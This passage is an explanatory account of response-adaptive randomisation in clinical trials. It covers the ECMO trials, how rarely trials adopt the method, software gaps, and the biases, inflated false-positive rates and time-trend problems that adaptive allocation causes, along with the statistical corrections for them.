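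Infants given conventional care did much better than the team had expected from the hospitals' own records. Eleven of 13 comparable infants had died there in 1982 and 1983, so the team had planned for a survival rate of 20%. In the trial, 60% of the infants given conventional care survived. With so few infants, the two rates are statistically compatible, and Ware acknowledged that the team had chosen the 13 earlier cases by looking for a group with high mortality. Even so, the result shows how risky it was for the Michigan team to rely on old death rates.

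The randomised stage alone gave a p-value of 0.054. Ware found it ironic that an ordinary trial with ten infants per arm would have had enough power to detect the difference the team expected. The twentieth infant was due to receive ECMO anyway and survived, and including that infant would have lowered the p-value to 0.043.

A much larger trial with ordinary fixed randomisation settled the question. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals. Of the 93 assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care (p = 0.0005). That is one extra survivor for every three or four infants assigned to ECMO. The data monitoring committee advised stopping the trial early because the advantage was clear.

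So the Michigan team had been right about ECMO, and many American doctors had not waited for the British result. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that hospitals in the United States adopted the treatment rapidly, but that the poor quality of the two early American trials held it back elsewhere. Elbourne (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled four trials and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by more than half, but noted that two of the trials had unusual designs that were difficult to interpret. An adaptive rule had given nearly all the patients in its trial the better treatment, but doctors in other countries did not trust the evidence it produced.

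### How much the episode explains

The next trials that Wilson and colleagues found after 1985 date from 2003. Robertson and colleagues attribute this gap largely to the ECMO controversy, which they say also slowed theoretical work. Opponents of RAR still cite the ECMO trial, but its imbalance resulted from its particular allocation rule, an urn that started with only two balls, and the lack of a burn-in (an initial period of fixed randomisation). Most later designs avoid these choices.

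The controversy can't explain why researchers hadn't taken up the method earlier. By 1985, Thompson's rule was 52 years old and Wei and Durham's urn was seven. In *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation and the Play the Winner Rule*, written when the trial came out, Paneth and Wallenstein (1985) said that clinical researchers had made little use of the play-the-winner method and that most paediatricians would not know it. Whatever held RAR back before 1985 may well have continued to do so afterwards.

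The gap also contains a trial that Wilson and colleagues missed. Robertson and colleagues describe this trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, published in 1994, which used the same urn rule with a burn-in to prevent large imbalances. Most of the trials Wilson and colleagues did find came from registries, and the main American registry opened only in 2000, so their search was bound to find fewer trials from the 1990s.

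The ECMO trial probably did make RAR harder to defend in a planning meeting, since any sceptic could bring it up. The evidence for a larger effect comes mainly from the recollections of statisticians who work on RAR. Other adaptive designs had no such scandal and also spread slowly. Hatfield, Allison and colleagues (2016) observed in *Adaptive designs undertaken in clinical research* that trials still did not routinely use adaptive designs, despite the prominence of these designs in statistical journals.

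### Counting the trials

Wilson and colleagues found 65 trials that had planned to use RAR by October 2023. Apart from the ECMO trial, all of them date from 2003 or later, or about three a year. Statisticians write articles about RAR much faster than trialists plan trials with it. In September 2026, Robertson and colleagues introduced the last part of one journal's collection of 19 articles on RAR.

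Of the 65 trials, 40 (62%) were at least partly phase II. Only 12 were purely phase III, and another six combined phases II and III. A quarter of the trials studied cancer, the most common subject. Of the 56 trials with a clear number of arms, 41 had more than two, which fits the finding that adaptation is more useful in such trials.

*Ready for the Clinic?* (Zetterstrom, Robertson and Villar, 2026) summarises two other collections of trials, which show a similar pattern. The first is a 2025 review by Oleksandr Sverdlov and colleagues, who searched a commercial database of regulatory documents. They too found mostly phase II trials, mostly with more than two arms, and mostly using Bayesian methods. The second is a running list that Lukas Pin and colleagues keep online. The typical trial on it enrolled about 300 patients in three or four arms, but sizes range from the 12 infants in Michigan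 to a planned 20,000 patients in the stroke trial ACT-GLOBAL.

These numbers are a tiny share of all registered studies. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, held more than 400,000 studies by late 2023. Even if only a quarter of them were randomised trials that could in principle have adapted their allocation probabilities, 65 would be fewer than one in a thousand. RAR is also uncommon among adaptive designs, and Wilson and colleagues note that group sequential designs are more common.

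Counting trials understates RAR's reach in one way, because a single platform trial can test many treatments. Wilson and colleagues counted 11 platform trials, one of which, the severe pneumonia trial REMAP-CAP, has 56 arms. A fairer estimate of the share of trials using RAR would also exclude those for which it makes little sense, such as two-arm trials whose outcomes take years to arrive. Nobody knows how many trials would remain, so although the counts show that RAR is rare, they don't show that it is neglected.

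Investigators in the United States led 63% of the trials, which Wilson and colleagues attribute partly to Berry Consultants and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. This suggests that RAR spread mainly where experienced statisticians were available to design and defend it.

### Which rules the trials chose

Investigators have used very few of the rules that statisticians have proved optimal. Bayesian methods were used in some way in 85% of the 65 trials, and 54 trials used a Bayesian rule to set the allocation odds, often a variant of Thompson sampling. Only five aimed for an optimal split such as RSIHR, and one used the randomised play-the-winner rule. Investigators planned to use a bandit algorithm in one trial that had not yet started, and would supply its details on request.

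Most trials also restricted the rule. Fifty-seven had a burn-in, typically covering about a fifth of the patients. Thirty-three limited how far the odds could move, and 20 of those gave the control arm a fixed share of patients. Viele's arithmetic on the control arm shows why a fixed share is sensible. But a fixed share also gives up Thompson sampling's proven guarantee that lost successes grow only with the logarithm of the trial's size. If the control is worse, the losses grow in proportion to the trial's size, as they do under equal randomisation.

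Two of the 37 ordinary trials with results stopped before RAR changed the odds of being assigned to each treatment, one because the treatment looked futile and the other because the disease was too rare to find patients. It's often hard to tell what happened in the other trials. Wilson and colleagues examined 64 reports of results, including several from each of five platform trials, and only 14 described how the odds had changed over time.

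### Did the trials save patients?

Wilson and colleagues report that the trials needed on average 22% fewer patients than planned. That saving should not be credited to RAR, because over 85% of the trials also planned other adaptations, most often the option to stop early. A trial that may stop early uses fewer patients on average than its maximum, even if it assigns them at fixed, equal odds.

The way the saving is calculated makes this problem worse. For 21 trials, Wilson and colleagues compared the final number of patients with the maximum allowed. A trial can't exceed its maximum by much, so almost any difference counts as a saving. For the other 15, they used the expected number, and seven of those trials were larger than expected. Isolating the effect of RAR would require comparing each trial with a version that had the same stopping rules but fixed allocation odds. Korn and Freidlin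 simulated that kind of comparison for two-arm trials and found no benefit.

The mean saving is also sensitive to a few extreme trials. The median was 16.8%. The largest saving, 92%, came from the trial of the very rare disease, which closed after recruiting four patients. Without that trial, the mean drops to about 19.5%.

In the 14 of 64 reports where Wilson and colleagues could make the comparison, no trial assigned more patients to the least effective treatment than to the most effective one. This is also encouraging, because Thompson sampling sometimes favoured the worse arm in the simulations, but the evidence is limited. In most of the other reports the comparison did not apply, for example because no treatment had proved effective. A trial that sent most of its patients to the worse arm would have had less chance of proving the other arm better, so it might have ended up among the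 reports that nobody could check. Fourteen trials are also too few to detect a small risk. If a rule favoured the worse arm in 4% of trials, 14 trials would still be more likely than not to include no such case.

### Software that can simulate trials but not run them

Researchers who want to use RAR need software before the trial to simulate whether the design is worth using and what its type I error and power would be. They also need software during the trial to update the allocation probabilities and assign patients. Zetterstrom and colleagues point out that only RAR creates this second need, since a trial that merely drops arms can keep its ordinary randomisation system.

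They found 16 open-source packages by October 2026. Together, these cover most of the families of rules, including urns, Bayesian methods, optimal splits and dynamic programming, but 11 implement only one method or a few related ones. The packages offer much less support for the conditions of a real trial.

| Feature | Packages that have it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Can stop a trial early | 9 |
| Allows for outcomes that arrive late | 7 |
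| Lets users write their own rules | 4 |
| Supports platform trials or similar designs | 3 |
| Handles time trends | 1 |
| Adjusts for missing outcomes | 0 |
| Can assign patients in a live trial | 0 |

blockRAR, the package that handles time trends (changes in patients or background care during the trial), accepts only yes-or-no outcomes. Late outcomes matter in most trials. In Wilson and colleagues' collection, the median time to observe the main outcome was 56 days. With that delay, a trial that recruits one patient a day would always have about 56 patients whose results could not yet influence the odds. Nine of the packages have no explicit way to handle late outcomes.

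Zetterstrom and colleagues left out commercial programs because readers would need a licence to check the assessments. Many of the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed used one such program, FACTS, from Berry Consultants. The shortage therefore mainly affects groups that cannot pay for such software or for consultants. Zetterstrom and colleagues are developing their own package, so they have some interest in finding gaps.

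The lack of software may be as much a result of low demand as a cause of it, since few people will build and validate a live randomisation system for three trials a year. Still, it makes RAR harder to adopt. An investigator can simulate the design for free, but must then program and validate the system that assigns patients to treatments.

### Bandits on websites

Internet companies face few of these obstacles. A company choosing which headline to show on its website can see within seconds whether a visitor clicked, and a bad choice loses a click. Robertson and colleagues attribute the popularity of Thompson sampling in machine learning to large gains in performance.

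In an early example from 2010, Lihong Li, Wei Chu, John Langford and Robert Schapire tested a bandit algorithm that chose which news story to feature for each visitor to Yahoo's front page. On records of 33 million page events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored who the visitor was.

News stories suit the bandit model because they go stale within a day or two, so nearly everyone who will ever see a story can be part of the experiment. In clinical trial terms, the patient horizon barely extends beyond the experiment, so it makes sense to maximise clicks during it.

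Even so, bandits have not replaced ordinary experiments on the web. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a page, usually with fixed odds, and compares the results, much as in a two-arm trial. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than 10,000 controlled experiments a year. No comparable public count of bandits exists, so their share is unknown. These companies have the engineers to build bandits and need no regulator's approval to use them, but they still run fixed-odds experiments in huge numbers. One likely reason is that a change to a checkout page may stay in place for years, so a reliable estimate of its effect matters more to the company than a few extra sales during the test.

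## Why adaptive allocation complicates tests and estimates

A reliable estimate is harder to get from an adaptive trial than from an ordinary one. The usual formulas treat the number of patients in each arm as unrelated to how those patients fared. Under response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), earlier outcomes help determine those numbers. This can bias the observed success rates, produce too many false positives and make confidence intervals too narrow. Statisticians have developed methods to address all three problems, but most of these methods reduce power or work well only in large trials.

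### How early bad luck persists

A trial of three patients is enough to show the bias. Treatments A and B each succeed half the time. The first patient gets A and the second gets B. The third gets whichever treatment did better, and a coin flip decides ties. The table shows A's average observed success rate at the end of the trial.

| A's first patient | B's first patient | Third patient gets | A's average observed success rate |
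|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | A | 75% |
| Failure | Success | B | 0% |
| Success | Success | A or B, by coin | 87.5% |
| Failure | Failure | A or B, by coin | 12.5% |

The four cases are equally likely, so A's observed rate averages 0.4375, although its true rate is 0.5. The same is true of B.

If A works for its first patient, it will probably get a second, whose result tends to pull the observed rate down from 100% towards the true rate. If A fails for its first patient, it probably won't get a second, and its observed rate will stay at zero. Early results that are too low therefore tend to be corrected less often than those that are too high.

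Every patient in this trial has at least an even chance of success. If someone pooled all the patients who received A across thousands of such trials, the treatment would have succeeded in about half of them. The bias appears because each trial reports its own success rate for A, so averaging those rates gives a trial with one patient on A as much weight as a trial with two.

Robertson and colleagues give a general formula for trials that do not stop early. If N is the number of patients on a treatment, p its true success rate and p̂ the observed one, then

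E(p̂) − p = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N)

The covariance on the right measures how much N and p̂ rise and fall together. It is positive for any rule that sends more patients to the arm that looks better, so the observed rate is too low on average. In the example, the covariance is 0.094 and the expected number of patients is 1.5, which gives the bias of 0.0625.

The bias is small in trials of ordinary size because its formula divides by E(N). *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that splits the first half of its patients evenly and then gives 90% of the rest to the leading arm. With 200 patients and two treatments that both succeed half the time, each observed success rate would be about one percentage point too low on average, with a standard error of about five points.

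Researchers running trials mostly care about the difference between two treatments, and the two biases partly cancel in that difference. The remaining bias can overstate or understate it. If A succeeded 50% of the time and B 30%, the three-patient trial would show an average difference of 19 points instead of 20. Robertson and colleagues report that the bias tends to be small for mild rules such as the randomised play-the-winner urn and can be larger for more aggressive ones. They also quote Thall, Fox and Wathen, who found that most of the bias in their simulations came from repeatedly comparing the treatments to decide whether to stop early. Trials with fixed odds that may stop early have the same problem.

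### Why more patients may not help

The Z test uses a threshold of 1.96 because only 5% of values in the standard normal distribution, a bell curve, lie further than that from zero. This threshold becomes accurate as the trial grows, both with fixed odds and under many adaptive rules. Robertson and colleagues explain that the main condition for adaptive rules is that the split between the arms settles at a predictable ratio and neither arm's share shrinks to zero.

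Thompson sampling breaks this condition when the treatments are equally good. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) proved in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that the usual statistic then does not approach a normal distribution as the batches grow. Suppose a trial has two batches of patients. It assigns the first batch at even odds, calculates the probability q that the new treatment is better, and then assigns each patient in the second batch to the new treatment with probability q. If the treatments are equivalent, q behaves like a p-value and is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the first batch is. Two identical trials may therefore split their second batches very differently, one 95:5 and the other 50:50.

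Suppose the first batch of patients strongly favours one treatment by chance. Most of the second batch then gets that treatment, so the second batch adds little to the comparison and does little to correct the chance difference. After a close first batch, the second is balanced and adds much more. Large chance differences are therefore diluted less than small ones, and extreme results occur more often than the normal curve predicts. In simulations of 100 patients that Robertson and colleagues cite, the softened Thompson rule of Thall and Wathen had a type I error rate of about 9% instead of 5%.

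Confidence intervals rely on the same normal curve, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference less than 95% of the time. This happens when two treatments are exactly equal, which is rare, but Zhang and colleagues found the same shortfall when the difference was small compared with the variation between patients. A bigger trial narrows the range of differences that cause the shortfall, but for any batch size there is some small difference for which the normal curve is a poor approximation. Investigators cannot rule out such a difference beforehand, because the purpose of the trial is to estimate the difference.

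### False positives under Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation can be far worse, even though it aims for a definite split, the one that gives the test the most power. Pin, Villar and Rosenberger (2025) found this in *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses* when they simulated trials of 50 patients in which both treatments had the same success rate, so every positive result was false. Each trial started with a burn-in that put equal numbers in each arm and ended with the ordinary Z test at the 5% level.

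| Success rate of both treatments | Equal randomisation | Neyman, burn-in of 2 per arm | Neyman, burn-in of 6 per arm | Neyman, burn-in of 15 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 82.2% | 45.3% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 61.9% | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 82.1% | 43.9% | 11.8% |

Most of these errors seem to occur when treatment fails for every early patient on an arm. Neyman allocation gives fewer patients to the arm whose outcomes vary less, so an arm with only failures has an estimated variation of zero and may get no more patients. The Z formula then compounds the error by treating that arm's success rate as exactly 0%, with no uncertainty. When the true rate is 20%, six failures in a row occur 26% of the time, so at least one arm would start that way in about 45% of trials. This is almost exactly the false-positive rate that Pin and colleagues found with a burn-in of six.

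A larger trial doesn't add data on an arm that no longer gets patients. Pin and colleagues also simulated trials of 1,502 patients based on CALISTO, a real trial of a drug for clots in the surface veins of the leg, where 94% of patients did well even on placebo. With a burn-in of two patients per arm, Neyman allocation had a type I error of 95.9%. The RSIHR split, which minimises failures for a given power, did nearly as badly as Neyman allocation in the smaller trials when success rates were low. That split was 24 years old by then, and Pin and colleagues believed nobody had documented the problem before.

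The 82% figure comes from one implementation of Neyman allocation. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*, targeted the same allocation with a different procedure and a burn-in of six patients per arm. Their type I error rate peaked at around 15% with both 50 and 250 patients. Pin and colleagues also reduced the original 82.2% to 8.2% by returning to equal allocation probabilities whenever an arm showed no variation.

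A longer burn-in reduces errors but leaves fewer patients who might gain from adaptation. With 200 patients and success rates of 20% and 50%, the RSIHR split produced 81.5 successes after a burn-in of six patients per arm and 76.4 after a burn-in of 60, against 70 under equal randomisation. The longer burn-in gave up nearly half of the gain, but it cut the type I error from 44.3% to 6.5% when both success rates were 20%. Most trials with RAR have a burn-in, but there is no accepted way to choose its length, according to *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a formula based on the trial's size, the expected difference between treatments and how fast the rule reacts to results.

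### Exact tests and built-in error limits

In a two-arm trial with yes-or-no outcomes, an exact test calculates the probability of every possible final result under the trial's allocation rule, instead of approximating it with a normal curve. The significance threshold is then set so that the chance of a false positive is at most 5%, whatever success rate the two treatments share. This guarantee holds for a trial of any size, provided patients' outcomes are independent and the success rates stay constant. Wei and colleagues, who reanalysed the Michigan ECMO trial in 1990, seem to have been the first to build such tests for adaptive trials. For a long time the calculation was practical only up to about 100 patients, but Baas and colleagues use an algorithm that can handle 1,000.

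Neyman allocation loses most of its apparent advantage under an exact test, because part of its extra power came from a test that declared a difference too easily. Baas and colleagues therefore tried building the error limit into the allocation rule. They considered rules that give each patient a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of receiving the control, depending on the results so far. They then used a computer to find the rule with the highest average power among those whose type I error, under the ordinary test, is at most 5% at each of 21 chosen success rates and at most 4.5% on average. One version also requires that at least half of the patients, on average, get the better treatment.

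The table compares that version with two others in trials of 50 patients. Each figure is a design's power under the exact test that suited it best.

| True success rates | Neyman allocation | Equal randomisation | Error limit built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 51.3% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| 10% and 40% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% and 60% | 55.7% | 53.5% | 57.0% |
| 70% and 90% | 37.1% | 39.1% | 43.8% |

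The gains in power almost vanish in larger trials. With 250 patients, the new rule's power was at most about 0.6 percentage points higher than that of equal randomisation, and in one case it was 3 points lower. The rule could still assign many more patients to the better treatment with little loss of power. Because the search checks only averages and a list of success rates, the trial still needs an exact test at the end for a full guarantee. The method also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next patient does.

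### Re-randomisation tests

A re-randomisation test makes no assumption about how outcomes arise. It starts from the hypothesis that every patient would have had the same outcome on either treatment. The analyst keeps the outcomes in their original order and reruns the allocation rule thousands of times to produce new sequences of assignments. The p-value is the share of these runs in which the difference between the arms is at least as large as in the real trial. Wei used this kind of reasoning to get a p-value of 0.051 for the Michigan trial, but there were so few infants that he could add up the probabilities exactly instead of simulating them.

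*Response-adaptive designs for binary responses* explains that the ordinary test goes wrong because it treats every sequence of assignments as equally likely, while an adaptive rule makes some sequences improbable and others impossible. Re-randomisation instead uses the probability of each sequence under the adaptive rule. It controls type I error in trials of any size, even if patients' prognosis changes over time. Robertson and colleagues cite a finding that 15,000 runs are enough to estimate even very small p-values.

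Re-randomisation tests can have low power, especially when the allocation rule reacts strongly to outcomes. In an extreme case, the deterministic play-the-winner rule, the first assignment determines all the others once the outcomes are fixed. Only two sequences are then possible, so the p-value can never fall below one half, however effective the treatment is. Rules with more randomness lose less power. Among the designs that Baas and colleagues compared, the ones with built-in error limits had some of the highest power under exact tests, but often the lowest under re-randomisation. They suspect this is because restricting the assignment odds to three values makes a few sequences much more probable than the rest. For re-randomisation, they recommend a version of Neyman allocation that returns to even odds whenever it would favour the arm that seems worse.

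### Corrections for larger trials

Many trials could update the odds only every few weeks, and Zhang and colleagues take advantage of this. Within one batch the odds are fixed, so the comparison between arms is an ordinary one. They calculate a separate Z for each of the k batches, using only that batch's patients, and combine them:

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ) / √k

The combined statistic approaches a normal distribution as the batches grow, even if the treatments are equivalent and the allocation odds never settle. The proof requires that these odds not become extreme too quickly. The method also handles changes over time that affect both arms equally.

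The drawback is that the combined test gives a lopsided batch as much weight as a balanced one. Suppose a trial has two batches of 100 patients, the first split 50:50 and the second 90:10. The test is then about as sensitive as an ordinary test on the pooled data with a quarter fewer patients.

Another approach is to reweight the patients. If a patient had only a 10% chance of getting a treatment and got it, the analyst counts that outcome ten times, to stand in for similar patients who got something else. Hadad and colleagues show that this removes the bias as long as the assignment probabilities are known and never reach zero. But the estimate's distribution can be far from normal, because the estimate is stable in trials where an arm started well and erratic in trials where it started badly and a handful of later patients carry enormous weights.

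Hadad and colleagues add a second set of weights, which reduce the influence of patients whose odds were extreme. The estimate's distribution then approaches normal as the trial grows, even if the odds do not settle, but the weights reintroduce a little bias in small samples. The number of patients needed depends on the trial. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the weighted method needed about 500 patients to control type I error, and the batch method was more reliable below about 300. In larger trials without changes over time, the weighted method had slightly more power.

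Anytime-valid methods offer the strongest guarantee, which can be understood through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and, before each patient's outcome, bets against the hypothesis that the treatments are equivalent, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Rejecting the hypothesis when the gambler reaches £20 is therefore a test at the 5% level, however many times anyone looks at the data. This holds under any allocation rule, because each bet is fair whichever treatment the patient was given.

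This protection covers far more than most trials need. Zhang and colleagues found that one widely used bound of this kind had very low power compared with methods based on normal approximations. A trial with a planned end and a limited budget would have to recruit many more patients to reach the same conclusion using such a bound.

### The Bayesian reply

Many supporters of RAR are Bayesians, and for them these corrections solve a problem that does not exist. For a two-arm trial with s₀ successes and f₀ failures on the control, and s₁ and f₁ on the new treatment, the probability of the whole record is

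(probability of the assignments) × p₀^s₀ (1 − p₀)^f₀ × p₁^s₁ (1 − p₁)^f₁

The first factor is the product of the probabilities that the rule set for each patient's assignment. Those probabilities depend on earlier observed outcomes, not on the unknown success rates p₀ and p₁. The factor is therefore the same for all values of p₀ and p₁, so it cancels out when we use Bayes' theorem to compare how well those values account for the record. If treatment A in the three-patient trial ends with one success and one failure, the conclusion about A is the same whether the third patient got A because it was ahead or because a list made in advance assigned it.

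The Bayesian argument is correct and consistent with the biased average of 43.75%, which is taken over all the trials that could have happened if the success rate were 50%. The Bayesian instead considers all the success rates that might be true, given the one trial that did happen.

A regulator has good reason to care about the trials that might have happened, because it judges many trials run by companies that profit from approval, and it wants to limit how many ineffective drugs it approves. Bayesian conclusions are right on average if the true effects are distributed as the prior assumes. If ineffective drugs are more common than the prior assumes, too many will be approved, and the company usually proposes the prior. Hadad and colleagues also warn that Bayesian estimates can perform poorly over repeated experiments. *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for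 COVID-19* (2020) states that all regulatory guidelines treat control of type I error as paramount in confirmatory adaptive trials.

Most Bayesian designers accept this in practice. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies published since 2010. In eight, researchers combined Bayesian allocation with decision rules that they judged by type I error or power. Three more used Bayesian allocation followed by a conventional final analysis. Designers who adopt Bayesian methods therefore still have to show how often their trials would go wrong.

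### Simulation and proof

Designers usually show this by simulation. *StratosPHere 2*, the protocol of a small phase II trial of two drugs for an inherited lung disease, is a typical case. The investigators simulated the trial 10,000 times. Their test was cautious, so they set the nominal threshold at 12.7% to get an actual error rate of 10%.

A simulation covers only the scenarios someone chose to run. In Pin and colleagues' trials of 50 patients with a burn-in of six per arm, the RSIHR split had a type I error of 4.8% when both treatments succeeded in 90% of patients, 6.0% when they succeeded in 70%, and 52.5% when they succeeded in 10%. Investigators who expected a high success rate could have run thousands of simulations in that range and noticed almost nothing wrong.

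Regulators have been wary for this reason. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (2022) quotes a description of the European Medicines Agency's position as of 2018, which was that a sponsor needed special justification for a design whose error control was shown only by simulation, particularly if a design with an analytical proof was available.

*Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2019) proves that reweighting the usual Z statistic keeps the chance of any false positive below a set limit in some adaptive trials with several arms. The proof covers many allocation rules but only normally distributed outcomes, and the method can lose power.

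Proof and simulation can also be combined. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment* describes how to simulate a design at many points and then prove a limit on how far the error can rise between them. For trials that compare several doses and drop the unsuitable ones, *Finite-Boundary Reduction and Exact Verification of Strong Familywise Error* (2026) proves which situations are the worst, so that a finite calculation covers all the others. That guarantee does not automatically apply if, for example, the timing of the analyses depends on the outcomes.

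A proof that a statistical test works applies to a trial only if the trial meets the proof's assumptions. Theorems had long shown that, with enough patients, ordinary tests work after many kinds of adaptive allocation, as long as both arms keep receiving a share of the patients. It took simulations of the CALISTO trial to reveal that one arm could receive very few patients almost from the start, so the theorems did not apply.

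### What remains difficult in small trials

In a 2020 paper quoted by Robertson and colleagues, Proschan and Evans wrote that response-adaptive randomisation "eliminates the great majority of standard analysis methods". This is no longer a strong objection in large trials, because several methods control type I error without giving up much power. One study in Song and colleagues' review simulated trials of 600 patients. The adaptive version put 58% of patients on the better treatment and had 85% power, compared with 74% power for equal randomisation with an ordinary t-test. Both had a type I error of about 5.2%. The adaptive version's more elaborate analysis may explain much of its extra power.

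Small trials can have valid tests too, if they use exact or re-randomisation methods, but the loss of power hurts them more. Pin and colleagues redesigned a 68-patient oesophageal cancer trial, with assumed success rates of 64% and 89%. They modified the RSIHR split to suit the score test, which estimates variation from both arms together and so is less distorted by an arm with no variation. The modified design was the only one they tried that kept type I error below 5%. It produced 55 successes on average, compared with 52 under equal randomisation, but its power was 61% rather than 76.5%.

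Researchers have studied estimates less than tests. Song and colleagues found that 23 of the 32 studies for which type I error was relevant had measured it, but only 8 of 35 had measured bias, and 5 of 12 had measured how often confidence intervals contained the true value. Doctors need to know how much a treatment helps as well as whether it works, and there is little evidence on how well adaptive trials estimate the size of the benefit. Researchers also haven't settled on a standard correction, so investigators must choose one and defend it. The five p-values from the Michigan trial showed how much can depend on that choice when there are few patients. These difficulties are greatest in trials for rare diseases, which also have some of the best reasons to adapt.

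## How changes over time can bias an adaptive trial

Several of the corrections in the previous section assume that each treatment's success rate stays the same from the first patient to the last. In a trial that runs for years, the rate often changes because background care improves or the people who enrol become healthier or sicker. Such trends do little harm to a trial with fixed assignment odds, but under RAR they can make a useless treatment look effective.

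### How a useless treatment gains five points

Suppose a new treatment has no effect. In the first period of the trial, 200 patients are split evenly between the two arms, and 30% recover in each. Then background care improves, and 50% of patients recover in both arms. Meanwhile, a few lucky results have led the trial to assign three patients to the new treatment for every one it assigns to the other arm.

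| | Recovered on control | Recovered on new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Period 2 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 75 of 150 (50%) |
| Both periods pooled | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |

In the pooled figures the new treatment looks 5.3 percentage points better. The table leaves out the lucky results themselves, which would widen the gap further. The gap arises because 60% of the patients on the new treatment joined in the better period, compared with a third of those on the control. In general,

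false difference = change in recovery rate × (late share of treatment arm − late share of control arm)

which here is 20 × (0.60 − 0.33) = 5.3 points. Comparing patients only with others from the same period removes it.

In a trial of this size, 5.3 points is about one standard error, so on its own it would not reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors. In a trial ten times larger with the same proportions, it would be 3.4 standard errors. Adding patients makes the false result more convincing because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the bias.

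The error can also reinforce itself if the allocation rule pools earlier and later results. When outcomes are improving over time, the leading arm gets more of the later patients, who would do better on any arm, so its lead grows and the odds of assignment shift further toward it. But when outcomes are getting worse, the leading arm gets more of the patients who do badly, and its lead tends to shrink.

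Fixed randomisation avoids this because each arm gets about the same share of its patients from each period. With 100 patients per arm in period 2, both arms would have had a pooled recovery rate of 40%. A fixed 2:1 split would work just as well, since the problem arises only when the odds of assignment to each arm change during the trial. Dropping or adding an arm can also change those odds, as *Effects of Allocation Method and Time Trends* points out, so RAR is not the only adaptive method at risk.

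Even fixed odds can't help if the treatment's effect changes during the trial, for example because a drug works against one variant of a virus but not the next. The trial then estimates an average effect over the months it ran.

### Where trends come from and how large they are

*Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (Chandereng and Chappell, 2019) lists many sources of trends. The disease can change, as AIDS did in the early 1990s. A new diagnostic test can reclassify patients into a different stage of a disease. Hospitals with different kinds of patients may join late, and a new trial may start with a queue of people who have run out of other options.

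An investigator could also create a trend on purpose by enrolling healthier patients as the trial goes on, hoping that a favoured treatment is ahead. This would make the leading treatment look better even if nobody could guess the next assignment, because that treatment gets most of the later patients.

*Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Proschan and Evans, 2020) lists drug resistance, seasons, new variants and vaccines as further sources of change in infectious disease trials. The Paxlovid trials show how much background risk can change. Among patients not given the drug, 6.5% were hospitalized or died in EPIC-HR, compared with 0.7% in the later British trial, where most patients were vaccinated. The trials enrolled different populations, but a single trial that ran throughout the pandemic could have faced much of the same change.

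There is less evidence on trends within trials. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that used RAR, recruited from 2006 to 2009 and enrolled more smokers and more patients who had already received the control treatment towards the end. In a 1987 paper cited by Chandereng and Chappell, Kalish and Begg found that moderate trends in outcomes were common in a sample of large American cancer trials. Robertson and colleagues complain that few researchers have tried to measure trends since, although the case against RAR depends heavily on how large the trends are.

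Proschan and Evans also cite I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, as showing the kind of imbalance that trends can produce under RAR. In that trial, 57% of patients on the drug neratinib had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of controls. But I-SPY 2 was designed to assign each drug more often to the subgroups it seemed to help, and neratinib targets HER2, so the design may explain much of the imbalance.

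### Which rules suffer most

In *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, Villar, Bowden and Wason simulated trials of 100 patients in which no treatment worked. The success rate started at 30% in every arm and rose steadily by 0 to 24 percentage points over the trial. Patients in the first block had equal odds of being assigned to each arm, and the rules then updated those odds after every block of 10 or 20 patients. They simulated each design 5,000 times. The table shows type I error in two-arm trials with blocks of 10, using ordinary tests or, for the Gittins rule, a version of Fisher's exact test.

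| Rule | No trend | Rise of 24 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | About 5% | About 5% |
| Biased coin aimed at RSIHR | Just above 5% | Just above 5% |
| Softened Thompson sampling | About 9% | Almost 15% |
| Randomised Gittins rule | About 5% | Almost 25% |

How much a time trend biases a trial depends on how far the allocation rule shifts the odds of assignment to each arm. When two treatments are equally good, the RSIHR target is an even split, so both arms usually get a similar mix of early and late patients. Thompson sampling and the Gittins rule, by contrast, can assign most patients to one arm because of chance results. Although RSIHR resists trends, it can produce many false positives when success rates are low.

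Villar, Bowden and Wason conclude that a trend is a serious concern only if it changes the outcome probability by more than about 25% relative to its starting value. For a starting rate of 30%, that is a rise of only about 8 points, which a new standard treatment could easily cause. In their simulations, the vulnerable rules already had substantial error rates with a trend of that size.

The trend can also come from changes in who joins the trial, not only from better care. The same team simulated 200-patient trials with three arms, in which patients with a certain biomarker had a 60% chance of success and the others 30%. The share of patients with the biomarker rose from 50% to 95% during the trial. When the analysis ignored the biomarker, the Gittins rule had a type I error rate of about 17%.

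### Why the bandit proofs do not cover this

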